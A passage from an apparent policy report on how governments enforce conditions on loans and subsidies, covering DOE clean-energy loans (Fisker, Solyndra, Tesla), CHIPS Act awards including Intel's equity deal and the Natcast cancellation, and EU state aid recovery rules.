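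Lenders can also release a loan in stages, as the borrower reaches agreed milestones. They usually take collateral, and they negotiate their rank, which is their place in the order of repayment if the borrower fails. A senior creditor collects its full debt before a junior one collects anything.

The Energy Department used all of these. Peter Davidson, who then ran its loan office, added that private investors had to put up at least 20 percent of each project's cost, so the owners had their own money at risk (*Testimony of Peter W. Davidson*, 2014).

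But a lender can choose not to use these rights. Nicholas Whitcombe, who had run the vehicle programme, told a congressional hearing that the department did not have to call in or renegotiate a loan when the borrower broke a financial covenant (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Green Energy Oversight*, 2013). A lender faces much the same decision as a state official with a clawback clause, but usually earlier, when more of the money has yet to be paid out.

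### Fisker: payments stopped, but four months late

Fisker Automotive, a Californian start-up, planned to sell a $100,000 plug-in hybrid called the Karma and then build a cheaper car in a former General Motors plant in Delaware. In April 2010 the Department of Energy agreed to lend it $529 million. According to the *Written Statement of Nicholas Whitcombe* (2013), every payment depended on progress with the two cars.

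Fisker had to start commercial production of the Karma by February 2011, and it told the department that it had done so. The department kept paying: $10 million in late February, $9 million in March, $10 million in April and $3 million in May. It stopped in June, when it concluded that Fisker had missed the milestone. By then it had paid out $192 million, including $32 million after the missed deadline.

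The four-month delay may have arisen partly because staff relied on information from Fisker. Whitcombe told the hearing that a senior Fisker executive certified compliance with each request for money, and that staff reviewed the certificate against other information. *Obama administration missed clues on Fisker* (Daly, 2013) quotes an internal credit report, according to which staff asked about delays to the Karma and got "varied and incomplete explanations". The milestone was also somewhat open to interpretation. Fisker's co-founder Bernhard Koehler testified that initial production began in March 2011 and serial production in June, while a congressman put the launch in September. Still, an engineer sent to the Karma's production line in Finland could probably have settled the question in a day or two.

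The department kept the suspension quiet until early 2012, while Fisker was trying to raise money from private investors. Whitcombe could not explain why. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, also said that in December 2011 the department had issued a waiver forgiving missed milestones and broken covenants. If so, it relaxed some of Fisker's obligations after already enforcing the most important one. The department never resumed the payments.

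In April 2013 the Department of Energy took back $21 million from Fisker. It had recovered about $28 million in total before selling the rest of the loan to an investor for $25 million in November, according to the Associated Press' *DOE Loses $139M On Loan To Electric Car Maker*. Fisker filed for bankruptcy on the day of the sale.

| | $ million | Share of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Never paid | 337 | 64% |
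| Paid and recovered | 53 | 10% |
| Paid and lost | 139 | 26% |

The department protected nearly three-quarters of its original commitment, as its spokesman said, but 86 percent of that protected money had never been paid out. It recovered 28 percent of the money it had paid out, less than the 40 percent assumed in the earlier example of a company's expected loss from a breach. Stopping payments in February would have saved up to $32 million more, but most of the loss came from money paid before Fisker missed the production milestone.

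Collateral did little to protect the loan. Whitcombe said that a start-up like Fisker could offer only intellectual property, machinery and whatever cash it held. The investor who bought the loan paid about 15 cents per dollar Fisker still owed.

The department may also have turned down a better deal. According to a slide shown at the hearing, its risk committee declined an offer from Fisker in May 2012 to repay about half of the loan immediately, more than $90 million, and give the department a high-yield note for the rest. Neither Whitcombe nor Fisker's founders said they knew of the offer, and the company might have needed new investors to fund it. The committee could reasonably have hoped for full repayment at the time, but if the offer was real, declining it cost the government roughly $40 million.

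### Solyndra: how the government lost its place in the queue

Solyndra, a solar panel maker in California, became the first company to receive a guarantee under the energy programme in September 2009, for a $535 million loan to build a factory. It collapsed two years later, after drawing about $528 million, and the government lost nearly all of it. Only about 1 percent of the loan was still undisbursed, compared with 64 percent when the department stopped paying Fisker.

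The Department of Energy could have stopped paying Solyndra sooner. In October 2010 Solyndra told the department that it had run out of cash. By the end of November the department had approved payments of $440 million, which left $95 million of the loan. On 1 December the company defaulted by failing to put $5 million into a reserve account, but the department made the December payment anyway. This account comes from *The Solyndra Failure* (2012), a report by the Republican staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Its conclusions are partisan, but it quotes many of the emails and term sheets at length.

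Solyndra needed about $150 million of new capital. Its largest investor, Argonaut, which managed money for a foundation set up by the Oklahoma billionaire George Kaiser, was reluctant to put in more money that would be repaid only after such a large government loan. Argonaut first asked the department to write off $335 million. The department refused, and on 7 December the talks seemed to have failed. The department's negotiator then made a final offer that if existing investors put in $75 million, they would receive the first $75 million from any liquidation.

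The two sides signed the restructuring in February 2011. It divided Solyndra's debts as follows.

| Place in the queue | Who had lent the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private investors (new money) | $75 million |
| 2 | Government | $150 million |
| 3 | Private investors (optional later money) | up to $75 million |
| 4 | Government and private investors, sharing equally in proportion to their loans | $385 million and $175 million |

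If a liquidation had raised $100 million, the investors would have received $75 million and the government $25 million. If it had raised $300 million and the optional money had never been lent, the first two groups would have been repaid in full, with $75 million going to the investors and $150 million to the government. The government would also have received 385/560 of the remaining $75 million, or about $52 million, for a total of about $202 million.

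Creditors often agree to such terms because a company that is about to close may be worth much more if someone pays to keep it open. The department's financial adviser estimated that immediate liquidation would recover $50 million to $100 million. A restructured Solyndra might be worth $200 million to $300 million, and restructuring would also give the department a claim on the parent company's assets. After subtracting the investors' $75 million, the adviser expected the government to recover 23 to 42 percent of its loan through restructuring, compared with 11 to 22 percent through liquidation.

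Those percentages make the restructuring look better than it was, because it also required the government to lend the last $95 million. The expected losses in dollars were

Liquidation: $440 million − ($50 to $100 million) = $340 to $390 million

Restructuring: $535 million − ($125 to $225 million) = $310 to $410 million

The midpoints are $365 million and $360 million, so on these estimates the government took more risk for almost no expected gain. The adviser also seems to have overlooked the investors' share of the fourth group, and including it would have cut the best case by about $23 million. But four days earlier the adviser had put the liquidation value at $15 million to $30 million, and with that figure the restructuring looks worthwhile. Physics Today's *DOE support of Solyndra cost US government a half-billion dollars* (2012) reports that analysts at the White House budget office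 were more pessimistic and warned that immediate liquidation would be cheaper. By 2012, the government expected to recover only $24 million.

This was close to Dewatripont and Maskin's refinancing problem, since the first $440 million was already spent. Politics may have made it harder to stop lending. President Obama had visited the factory in May 2010, and Argonaut's negotiator complained in an email that the department cared more about appearances than economics. But the negotiator also wrote that the department would rather see Solyndra go bankrupt than appear to enrich its investors by writing down the loan. Giving those investors priority in repayment avoided a visible write-down.

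Congress had tried to prevent this. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires a guaranteed loan to be "subject to the condition that the obligation is not subordinate to other financing". The department's outside lawyers wrote in a draft memo that this condition prohibited putting the government behind other lenders. The department's own lawyers decided that it applied only when the government first made the guarantee, and the outside firm never finished its memo. The House staff report calls the restructuring illegal. The department's reading is at least strained, since a ban that applies only at signing gives taxpayers little protection.

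A second safeguard failed. Regulations required the department to consult the Treasury before any substantial change to a guarantee's financial terms, but it did not do so for the restructuring. Treasury officials later told their inspector general that they were unsure whether the rule covered the restructuring. A consultation requirement is weak if the agency it binds can decide that it doesn't apply.

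The department had also relied on Solyndra's own statements. After a four-year investigation, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Special Report* (2015) found that the company had given the department inaccurate and misleading certifications, both when applying for the loan and while drawing it. Department staff had missed several chances to notice. Fox News reported that the Justice Department declined to prosecute any Solyndra officials, and that the executives denied misleading anyone.

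### Tesla and the 2 percent loss

Tesla borrowed $465 million from the vehicle programme in January 2010 to reopen a car plant in Fremont, California. It finished repaying the loan in May 2013, nine years early. A Tesla executive told the Center for Public Integrity that the company had raised new money to repay it. In his testimony, Davidson credited Tesla with more than 3,000 full-time jobs, far more than it first estimated.

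Early repayment is good for the lender, but it normally ends the loan's covenants too. That hardly matters if the covenants exist to protect the lender's money. But if a government used a loan to impose a condition on conduct, such as how an AI developer secures its models, the borrower could end that condition by repaying early.

Davidson put the losses on the whole portfolio at about 2 percent. This is good for a programme meant to take risks that banks would not, and Congress had set aside several times as much to cover losses. But the average depends heavily on large, established borrowers. Ford accounted for $5.9 billion of the vehicle programme's $8.4 billion. The programme's three young carmakers, Tesla, Fisker and the Vehicle Production Group, which made vans for wheelchair users, together borrowed about $707 million. The government lost $181 million of that, or 26 percent, including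 $42 million on the Vehicle Production Group.

Some of the programme's most effective enforcement attracted less attention. In 2013 the department cancelled guarantees on almost $1.6 billion of loans to two solar companies because the companies seemed unlikely to meet the conditions for receiving their first payment. Neither had drawn any money, so the department had nothing to recover.

### Lending before the monitoring was ready

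The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *DOE Loan Programs* (2014) that the Department of Energy had made loans and paid out money from 2009 to 2013 without a fully developed system for monitoring the loans. Five borrowers had defaulted by early 2014.

The auditors examined 10 of the 36 loans and guarantees made by March 2013, a varied but not representative sample. The department's own rules required regular credit reports to give early warning of trouble. It had not produced 24 of the 88 reports due on these loans by May 2013, mostly because it produced no credit reports at all until August 2011, two months after it stopped paying Fisker. By then it had paid out more than $4.7 billion on the ten loans.

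Understaffing was a large part of the problem. The department created a risk management division in February 2012, but 11 of its 16 posts stayed empty until late 2013. The branch for troubled loans had filled only one of its five posts by February 2014. For two troubled loans in the sample, staff never wrote the formal rescue plan the rules required. In one case, officials had known for at least ten months that the borrower would probably default. They had produced about 20 documents on the case, but no single plan for managers to approve.

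The auditors did find that staff generally followed the rules for approving payments and properly recorded their review of nearly all the 30 requests to amend or waive loan terms. Such requests were common, averaging three per loan across the ten loans within a few years. The finding about records doesn't show whether staff were right to grant them.

The department replied that it had never paid a borrower without confirming that all the conditions were satisfied. That is hard to reconcile with the Fisker loan unless "confirming" includes accepting a certificate that later proved wrong. The department also argued, plausibly, that combining its analyses of a troubled loan into one document would not have made them more effective. Its argument that low losses showed the monitoring worked is weaker, because low losses could equally reflect borrowers who would have repaid without much monitoring.

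The department eventually carried out all four of the audit's recommendations. It revised its credit manual in December 2015 and had updated its software by February 2016. It started yearly checks on its monitoring, and finished the risk division's procedures by March 2017. GAO closed the staffing recommendation only after seeing a new plan in February 2019, nearly ten years after the Solyndra guarantee. The department had filled the key posts partly by reducing the number it planned for, on the grounds that it had less money outstanding.

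Laws passed in 2021 and 2022 expanded the programme again, raising its lending authority to more than $400 billion, and its staff grew from 104 in 2020 to 412 in 2024. GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2025) found that the guidance for reviewing applications was sometimes wrong, outdated or contradictory. Officials also decided early in the process whether a project was innovative, so they could guarantee one that no longer qualified. The department accepted three of GAO's four recommendations, and all four were still open when GAO last updated its list. The audit covered how the department chose borrowers, not how it monitored them afterwards, so it can't show whether the earlier improvements lasted.

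### Loans revised since 2025

Since 2025 the department has changed many more loans, though mostly not because borrowers broke the conditions. In January 2026 it said it had restructured, revised or cancelled more than $83 billion of the roughly $104 billion in loans and commitments inherited from the Biden administration, or was in the process of doing so. It presented this as a shift in energy policy from wind and solar towards gas and nuclear.

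Some decisions reflected both policy and doubts about the project. In July 2025 the department cancelled a $4.9 billion conditional commitment to Grain Belt Express, a long-distance power line. It said the project was unlikely to meet the conditions for a guarantee and that federal support was not critical. A few months later it renegotiated a $2.26 billion loan for a Nevada lithium mine before paying out any of the money. The new terms postponed some repayments and gave the department a small stake in the company and the mine.

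These cases confirm how much power a lender has before it pays. They also show that borrowers face the same risk as Kydland and Prescott's oil companies, since a new government may want different terms after a company has planned around a promised loan. The cases are not evidence of stricter enforcement, because if a department can withdraw a loan when its priorities change, keeping every promise may not make a borrower any safer.

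### YRC: the money came back, but the jobs did not last

The government recovered all the money from a pandemic loan to the trucking company YRC, unlike its loan to Fisker. In July 2020 the Treasury lent YRC, which was in financial trouble, $700 million under an emergency law for businesses important to national security. About $300 million was for costs such as health and pension contributions, and $400 million was for trucks and trailers. The Treasury also took almost 30 percent of the company's shares.

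The law required borrowers to keep at least 90 percent of their March 2020 workforce, but only until 30 September 2020, less than three months after the loan. Its limits on executive pay and its ban on dividends and share buybacks lasted longer. The company, by then renamed Yellow, closed in the summer of 2023, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The closure did not break the employment condition, which had expired almost three years earlier.

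The Treasury still got back its full principal with interest in early 2024. Yellow owned a large network of truck terminals, and rival companies paid about $1.9 billion for many of them in the bankruptcy. Good collateral protected the Treasury's money when Yellow failed, but it could not restore the job requirement, which had already ended.

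## What became of the conditions on US chip subsidies?

Congress wanted some conditions on its chip subsidies to last ten years, far longer than YRC's employment condition. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for companies that build or equip semiconductor factories in the United States. The Department of Commerce made the first final award in September 2024, and a new president took office four months later, when most of the money was still unpaid. The programme therefore shows what can happen to conditions when the government changes, even if no company has broken them.

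### Conditions set by Congress and by the department

The statute sets the strictest conditions. Under the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives*, Commerce must set start and finish dates for each project and, if the company misses them, recover up to the whole award in steps. It can waive the recovery only after formally finding that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause of the delay, and it must then notify Congress within 15 days.

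For ten years after an award, the company and its corporate group also may not significantly expand chip manufacturing in China or another "foreign country of concern". The implementing regulation, the eCFR's *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*, exempts existing factories for older kinds of chip and new ones that mainly serve the local market. If a company plans a forbidden expansion, Commerce gives it 45 days to prove it has dropped the plan. If the company doesn't, Commerce must recover the full award unless the company agrees to measures that reduce the security risk. Commerce must also recover the full award if a company knowingly does joint research on sensitive technology with certain foreign entities or licenses such technology to them.

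Commerce added other conditions in its contracts. As GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025) explains, companies pay for construction first and receive each instalment after proving they have reached a milestone, such as installing equipment or producing a minimum number of chips. The first 40 projects had 161 milestones between them, the last of which falls in 2033.

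GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) describes three kinds of deadline in these contracts. A company can miss a milestone's anticipated date without penalty. If it misses the later due date, it loses the instalment tied to that milestone. If it misses the clawback date for the whole project, Commerce can demand back what it has already paid.

Companies that received more than $150 million for a project generally had to share unusually high profits with the government. Commerce negotiated such terms for 27 of the 40 projects. The median threshold for sharing was $7.7 billion in profits, and the median share was 22 percent. Commerce wanted the terms to discourage applicants from understating their likely profits to get a bigger grant, and it did not expect to collect much.

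The law also made applicants commit to training workers and widening access to jobs. Commerce went further by considering services such as childcare when it chose projects. The law's clawback provisions cover delays, foreign expansion and sensitive technology, but not these promises to workers.

### Intel's grant becomes a shareholding

In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel $7.865 billion for six projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, and for training. Intel had received about $2.2 billion by August 2025, when President Trump asked for part of the company. By his account, quoted in Fortune (2025), he told Intel, "I think you should pay us 10% of your company," and Intel agreed.

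Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 25 August, sets out the deal. Intel issued the government 433.3 million shares, equal to 9.9 percent of the company, at an average of $20.47 each. In return, the government would pay the remaining $5.7 billion early. The shares also covered $3.2 billion that Intel could still earn from Secure Enclave, a separate programme to supply chips for defence. Intel placed 158.7 million of the shares in escrow, to be released as Secure Enclave payments arrived.

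An amendment on 27 August rewrote the conditions on the main award. A second notice, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 29 August, lists the changes.

| Condition in the 2024 contract | After the amendment |
|---|---|
| Reach project milestones before payment | Dropped |
| Share profits above a threshold | Dropped |
| Follow workforce policies | Dropped, except where a law requires them |
| Limit expansion in countries of concern | Kept |
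| Limit joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Kept |
| Spend no grant money on dividends, share buybacks or foreign factories | Kept |
| Sell no controlling stake to certain foreign buyers | Kept |

Intel's press release overstated the change in its subsidy conditions by announcing that the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the first $2.2 billion would be removed to create "permanency of capital". Intel no longer faces a clawback for failing to finish its factories, but according to the later notice, Commerce may still demand some or all of the money back if Intel breaks one of its remaining duties.

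Commerce changed the definition of a finished project. According to GAO, Intel's projects would now count as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, the amount of the award. Intel certified that it had already spent that much, so Commerce treated all six projects as complete and stopped asking for reports on the old milestones. Five days earlier, Intel had said its newest Arizona factory would begin high-volume production later that year.

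The amendment resembles Comerica's in Texas, which kept the job target but broadened the definition of a job. The amendment also avoided the statute's strict test for a waiver, because a completed project cannot miss its deadline. It is uncertain whether the law allows this. Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or a later administration could find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

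### Do shares protect the public better than a clawback?

The administration has a strong financial case. GAO valued the government's stake at $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026, when Intel's shares closed at $102.99. That is five times the $8.9 billion price, although it includes the shares placed in escrow. The 274.6 million shares that Intel issued at closing for $5.7 billion were worth $28.3 billion. A clawback normally recovers no more than the subsidy and interest. Intel's argument about permanent capital is also reasonable, since private investors may hesitate to finance a company that could owe the government billions.

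But the government would have made this profit whether or not Intel built the factories. If Intel prospered but abandoned its Ohio project, the 2024 contract would have let Commerce withhold the remaining instalments for that project and try to recover earlier ones. Commerce now has no such remedy, and Intel's share price might even rise if investors thought the factory was a bad investment. If Intel collapsed, the shares would be worth very little, because shareholders are repaid last. A clawback might not recover much either, but under the contract the government would have kept any money it had not yet paid.

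Early payment also weakened the conditions that Intel still has to meet. The earlier formula for a company's expected loss, with the same invented probabilities, gives a rough idea of the effect. Before the deal, breaking the limit on expansion in China would have cost Intel an average of

0.8 × (0.9 × $5.7 billion + 0.5 × 0.4 × $2.2 billion) = $4.5 billion

With the whole award paid, the expected loss is

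0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $7.9 billion = $1.3 billion

Intel could probably repay more than the 40 percent assumed here. If it could repay everything, the expected loss would fall from $5.0 billion to $3.2 billion. Intel would also have collected the instalments eventually if it had met its milestones, so the deal only made the government lose its leverage sooner.

The government's Intel shares give it little control in exchange. It has no board seat or special right to information, and it must usually vote as the board recommends. Since August 2026 it has been free to sell the shares through broad public offerings.

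Two parts of the agreement do work like conditions. The first is a warrant, which lets the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. At the July 2026 price, and ignoring the effect of the new shares on that price, the warrant would be worth

240.5 million × ($102.99 − $20) = $20.0 billion

The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) notes that Intel's finance chief described the deal as a way to deter such a sale. The warrant is easy to enforce, because ownership is simpler to verify than a job count and the government doesn't have to recover any cash. But it lasts only five years, and it would be worthless if Intel sold the business in a crisis while its shares were below $20.

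The escrow arrangement also penalises Intel if it fails to earn the Secure Enclave money, by giving the government half of the remaining escrowed shares for nothing and cancelling the rest. This applies whatever the reason for non-payment, including when the government decides not to pay. If all the shares were still in escrow, the government could pay $3.2 billion for 158.7 million of them or pay nothing and receive 79.4 million. Not paying would be better for it financially whenever the share price was below $40, about twice the price in the deal.

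Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service worry about "inefficiency, politicization, and favoritism". Favouritism could appear in enforcement, because a government that owns part of a company loses money when it penalises that company. The direct loss would be small, since recovering $7.9 billion from Intel might reduce the value of a 9.9 percent stake by about $0.8 billion. A president who had celebrated the investment might be more concerned about the embarrassment of penalising the company.

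Commerce could have asked for shares and still kept the milestones, though Intel would presumably have wanted something else in return. By the test used earlier for amendments, the deal was not simply a favour to Intel, because the public received a valuable asset for the conditions it gave up. It was a poor trade only if the factories mattered more than the money, as they did to Congress when it passed the law.

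### What happened to the other awards

From January 2025 to April 2026, Commerce amended contracts with 14 companies, and most of the changes were much smaller than those in Intel's deal. Commerce revised nine companies' workforce terms, including by removing childcare requirements and giving companies more freedom in spending training money. It also removed profit-sharing from two projects and revised it for a third, a count that seems to exclude Intel's.

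Only two companies apart from Intel changed their milestone dates, but one of them kept its due dates and clawback date. The other moved all three kinds of date for two projects, which it now expects to finish two years late. That company told GAO it wanted to add a project elsewhere that could open sooner. GAO does not name the company, but Micron is a likely candidate, because it announced in November 2025 that its first New York factory would open in 2030 instead of 2028.

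The public may benefit from getting a different factory sooner. But the statute allows a waiver only for delays beyond the company's control, and a company's decision to reorder its projects hardly qualifies. Commerce could move the clawback date by amending the contract, without finding that the delay met that test.

The original system seems to be working for the remaining contracts. By April 2026, companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones and had met every due date the contracts set for them. Nine unfinished milestones had passed their anticipated dates, but none had reached its due date, so the clawback for late projects has not yet been seriously tested. Commerce also appears to check costs before it pays, since it reduced five of the 24 milestone payments by an average of $15.4 million and increased one by $9 million.

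Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion by then, or 42 percent of its awards. Excluding Intel, it had paid about $5.2 billion of $23.3 billion, or 22 percent, so it can still withhold more than three-quarters of the money promised to the other recipients.

The administration has also tried to get more investment for each dollar of subsidy. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told senators in June 2025 that the government should pay 4 percent or less of a project's value. Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC met that standard by promising to invest more, although Micron also received another $275 million. Samsung's award was still 12.8 percent of its planned investment. The Congressional Research Service found no factory award that Commerce had publicly cancelled or reduced by July 2026.

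Companies without a final contract had less protection. Twelve companies with preliminary agreements still had no final award on the public record in June 2026. One was apparently the chipmaker Wolfspeed, whose $750 million was still listed as a "proposed award" by NIST, the Commerce agency that runs the programme.

Several newer awards give the government shares from the start. USA Rare Earth, which plans to mine and process materials for magnets, gave Commerce shares worth $277 million in return for a grant of the same size, and warrants worth about $302 million in return for a $1.3 billion loan. When Commerce announced a round of research funding in July 2026, NIST described the shares as a way "to enhance the return for the U.S. taxpayer". Outsiders will find some of these deals hard to assess because GAO withheld details of several as proprietary.

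### Natcast and the cancelled research awards

Commerce treated research bodies much more harshly than chipmakers. Congress had provided another $11 billion for research and told Commerce to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center. The Biden administration chose a new non-profit, Natcast, to run it. The administration and Natcast signed a ten-year agreement on 16 January 2025, four days before the change of president. The agreement brought Natcast's funding to $7.4 billion, required Commerce to pay every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones, and restricted the government's right to end it.

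Those restrictions lasted seven months. In a letter to Natcast's chief executive, Lutnick (2025) declared the agreement void and complained that it was "purporting to tie future administrations' hands". He argued that Commerce had created a corporation to act as a government agency, which federal law forbids unless Congress specifically authorises it. He also objected that most of Natcast's executives had previously worked for Commerce or advised it. He did not accuse Natcast of missing a milestone. In a Department of Commerce press release, he called the organisation a "semiconductor slush fund".

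The Justice Department supported Lutnick's legal argument. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang 2025) reported that the department had informally advised the Biden administration that the plan was lawful, but now considered that advice mistaken. Lutnick may have been right about the law, but Natcast could not easily have predicted the reversal.

Lutnick announced that he was "clawing back" $7.4 billion. That was the whole award, so it probably included a lot of money that Commerce had never paid. Commerce recovered most of what it had paid, but not the $64.1 million that had already gone to third parties for leases and other costs. Natcast dismissed its staff and closed in September 2025. The recovery was not enforcement of a performance condition, because Commerce did not claim that Natcast had broken one.

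In December 2025, Commerce ended a $285 million award for a research institute on computer models of chip production. It used a clause that allowed termination "for convenience", so it did not have to allege any failure. Officials told GAO that the institute did not fit the administration's priorities.

A company developing ways to package chips received $11.3 million for milestones it completed up to April 2025. It then completed more milestones, but Commerce paid nothing for them, and the company stopped work in February 2026. Like the oil companies in Kydland and Prescott's example, it had invested first and then depended on what the government decided.

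In total, Commerce cancelled $7.8 billion of research awards. GAO estimated that the change of plan for the technology centre alone caused a delay of at least two years. A former Commerce official told Zhang that many companies would probably "decide not to engage" after spending years on Natcast. The administration argues that its replacement scheme will move faster and earn taxpayers a return, but GAO found that Commerce had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements for the centre.

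### Did the conditions outlast the government that set them?

Some conditions outlasted the government that wanted them. Most chipmakers kept their milestones and deadlines after the change of president, and Intel is still not allowed to expand freely in China. But the new administration had little reason to oppose the limit on China, so the limit's survival is only weak evidence that a statute can protect a condition the government dislikes.

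The research programme is a better test, because the law required things that the administration did not treat as urgent. Congress required Commerce to maintain an advisory committee of outside experts, but Commerce let it lapse in November 2025. Commerce published a charter for the technology centre in April 2026, but officials said the following month that they had not begun working with the other federal agencies the law names as participants. After GAO's audit, Commerce agreed to write plans for both. The statute kept these duties in force and gave auditors requirements to check against, but it did not make officials carry them out on time.

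Conditions that existed only in a contract were the easiest to remove. Childcare and profit-sharing cost the companies money, and the new administration did not insist on them, so both parties could gain from amending the contract. Workers who might have used the childcare had no say in the matter. A safety condition on an AI developer would be similarly easy to remove if it depended on a contract that the developer and a new administration could agree to rewrite. The same administration was revising most of the energy loans it had inherited, and in 2025 it revoked its predecessor's order on AI infrastructure.

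The U.S. Code requires Commerce's inspector general to audit the factory awards within four years of the first payment, so the deadline is no earlier than September 2028. The auditors must check whether companies kept their commitments to workers and communities, but Commerce has already changed the workforce terms for at least nine companies.

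## Does Europe recover aid when conditions are broken?

The Commerce Department needed only Intel's consent to drop the milestones from Intel's contract. A government in the European Union that wanted to soften a company's terms would often also need approval from the European Commission, the EU's executive. EU law restricts state aid, which is a selective advantage that a government gives a company out of public money and that may distort competition. Member states normally have to notify the Commission of new aid and wait for its approval, and an alteration to approved aid counts as new aid.

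In principle this reduces the time inconsistency that leads governments to excuse companies, because the Commission doesn't have to win votes in the town where the factory is. But the Commission still depends on the national government to collect the money, and has sometimes been lenient itself.

### Unlawful aid and misused aid

The Commission orders recovery of aid for two reasons, and only one involves a broken condition. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2015/1589* (2015) defines both. Aid is unlawful if a government pays it without the approval that Article 108 of the EU treaty requires, even if the company kept every promise it made. Aid is misused if a company uses it in breach of the decision that approved it, which is much closer to the kind of breach that triggers an American clawback. A total for all the aid recovered on the Commission's orders therefore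 doesn't show how often governments enforce conditions, unless it separates the two.

Even misuse covers fewer broken promises than the name suggests, because it includes only breaches of the Commission's decision. Suppose a regional government requires a company to create 500 jobs, but the Commission's approval doesn't depend on them. If the company creates only 300, it has broken its contract with the region but hasn't misused aid in this sense, so the region has to enforce the contract itself. The same would apply to a safety condition on an AI developer if a government put it in the grant agreement but the Commission's approval didn't depend on it.

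The Commission can attach its own conditions and reporting duties to an approval. If it seriously doubts that a company is complying, its officials can enter the company's premises and copy its records. Competitors have a strong motive to notice breaches and can submit formal complaints about misuse of the aid.

The Commission's emergency powers are weaker for misused aid than for unlawful aid. If a competitor faces serious and irreparable harm, the Commission can order a government to recover unlawful aid provisionally, before the investigation ends. When aid has been misused, it can order the government to suspend the aid but not to recover it provisionally, because the Commission has already approved that aid.

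### Who has to collect the money

The Commission orders the member state to recover the aid from the company under national procedures, with interest from the day the company received it. If the government doesn't comply, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. If the government then ignores the judgment, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for fines, which taxpayers pay even though the company may still have the aid.

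The Commission has ten years to recover aid. For unlawful aid, the period starts on the day of the award. It restarts whenever the Commission takes a step in the case, and it pauses while the EU courts consider the Commission's decision. The regulation applies the same limit to misused aid with the necessary changes ("mutatis mutandis"), but does not specify whether the ten years then run from the award or from the breach. If they run from the award, it could be too late to recover the aid when a 15-year condition is broken after year ten.

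A company can't avoid repaying aid to its own government by citing the ten-year limit, which applies only to the Commission's power to order recovery. Lexxion's *i) Investor-State Arbitration ii) Recovery of Incompatible State Aid* describes a Portuguese case in which the Court of Justice held this after a recipient refused to repay. National law may set other limits on collection.

### The five-year rule

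The EU also helps pay for business subsidies, mainly through the European Regional Development Fund. National and regional bodies called managing authorities choose the projects and deal with the companies. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU support for productive investments in businesses* (2018), the fund set aside more than €75 billion for such investments between 2000 and 2013.

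A company that takes this money must generally keep the investment in place for five years. Member states can reduce this to three years for small and medium-sized firms, which have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets. If the company breaks the rule, the managing authority must recover the EU's contribution. But since 2010, a company that stops production because of a non-fraudulent bankruptcy has not had to repay.

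The EU has twice moved the start of the five-year period. It began with the grant decision under the 2000–2006 rules and with the completion of the project under the 2007–2013 rules. Under the 2014–2020 rules, it began with the final payment or on a date set in the state aid decision. Those rules also required larger companies to repay aid if they moved production outside the EU within ten years. These changes made the obligation last longer, but when all five years fall after the final payment, officials can enforce the rule only by clawing back the aid.

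The Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined 41 completed projects worth between €0.1 million and €91.7 million in Austria, the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy and Poland. The auditors reviewed the files, visited the sites and collected further information from the companies. They had already checked all 41 in compliance audits and chose them partly by size, so the sample can't be used to estimate a breach rate for the whole fund.

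| | Lasted | Partly lasted | Did not last | Impossible to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and equipment, end of required period | 35 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Buildings and equipment, at the audit | 31 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Results such as jobs, end of required period | 14 | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Results such as jobs, at the audit | 21 | 11 | 8 | 1 |

Almost every company had kept its buildings and equipment for as long as the rule required. The one clear failure was a solar-cell factory in Burgenland, Austria, which went bankrupt after receiving about €14 million in public money. Officials had earlier cut its target for new jobs from 113 to 90.

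The results were much harder to assess. For 19 projects, nobody could tell whether the benefits had lasted to the end of the required period, because the authorities had not collected the data or no longer had the documents. This is partly because the rule requires a company to keep its machines but not the jobs that justified the grant.

A Czech company took advantage of the rule's narrowness. It received €0.6 million to build a training centre, kept the centre for the required three years, and soon afterwards turned most of the building into offices. The auditors concluded that the company had really needed offices, but the programme expressly excluded new office buildings from funding.

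Jobs also did not last as well as the equipment. By mid-2016, employment at the larger companies was on average 6 percent lower than when their projects finished, but 1 percent higher at the smaller ones. The economic crisis was partly responsible for the decline, and the auditors had no comparison group of unsubsidised companies.

### When does a missed job target lead to repayment?

Managing authorities could add binding job targets to the EU's rule, but enforcement of these targets varied widely. The two German authorities required full repayment if a company missed its target by any amount, although Saxony could make exceptions. The Czech authorities demanded full repayment from companies that fell below 95 percent of their target and nothing from the rest. Polish authorities took no money back from companies that reached at least 90 percent. A company that created 92 of 100 promised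 jobs could therefore owe its whole grant in Saxony or the Czech Republic and nothing in Poland.

A sharp threshold also gives everyone a reason to change the target. Under the Czech rule, one job could decide whether a company kept its full grant or lost all of it. The European Court of Auditors found that companies could often renegotiate binding targets or deadlines before the required period ended, to match what they were likely to achieve. The auditors accepted that changes were sometimes justified, for example after an outside shock, but warned against allowing them almost as a rule. Italy avoided such a threshold for disused equipment by recovering aid proportionally, but companies there could still owe everything if they missed their employment targets.

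None of the five countries had reliable statistics on compliance with the five-year rule, so it is impossible to say how often their authorities recovered money. Monitoring was limited in some places. Under one Polish procedure, authorities checked 5 percent of the projects completed five years earlier, and some Italian companies only had to send one self-declaration. Authorities had to report breaches to the Commission each year, but the Commission could not show the auditors what it had done about those reports.

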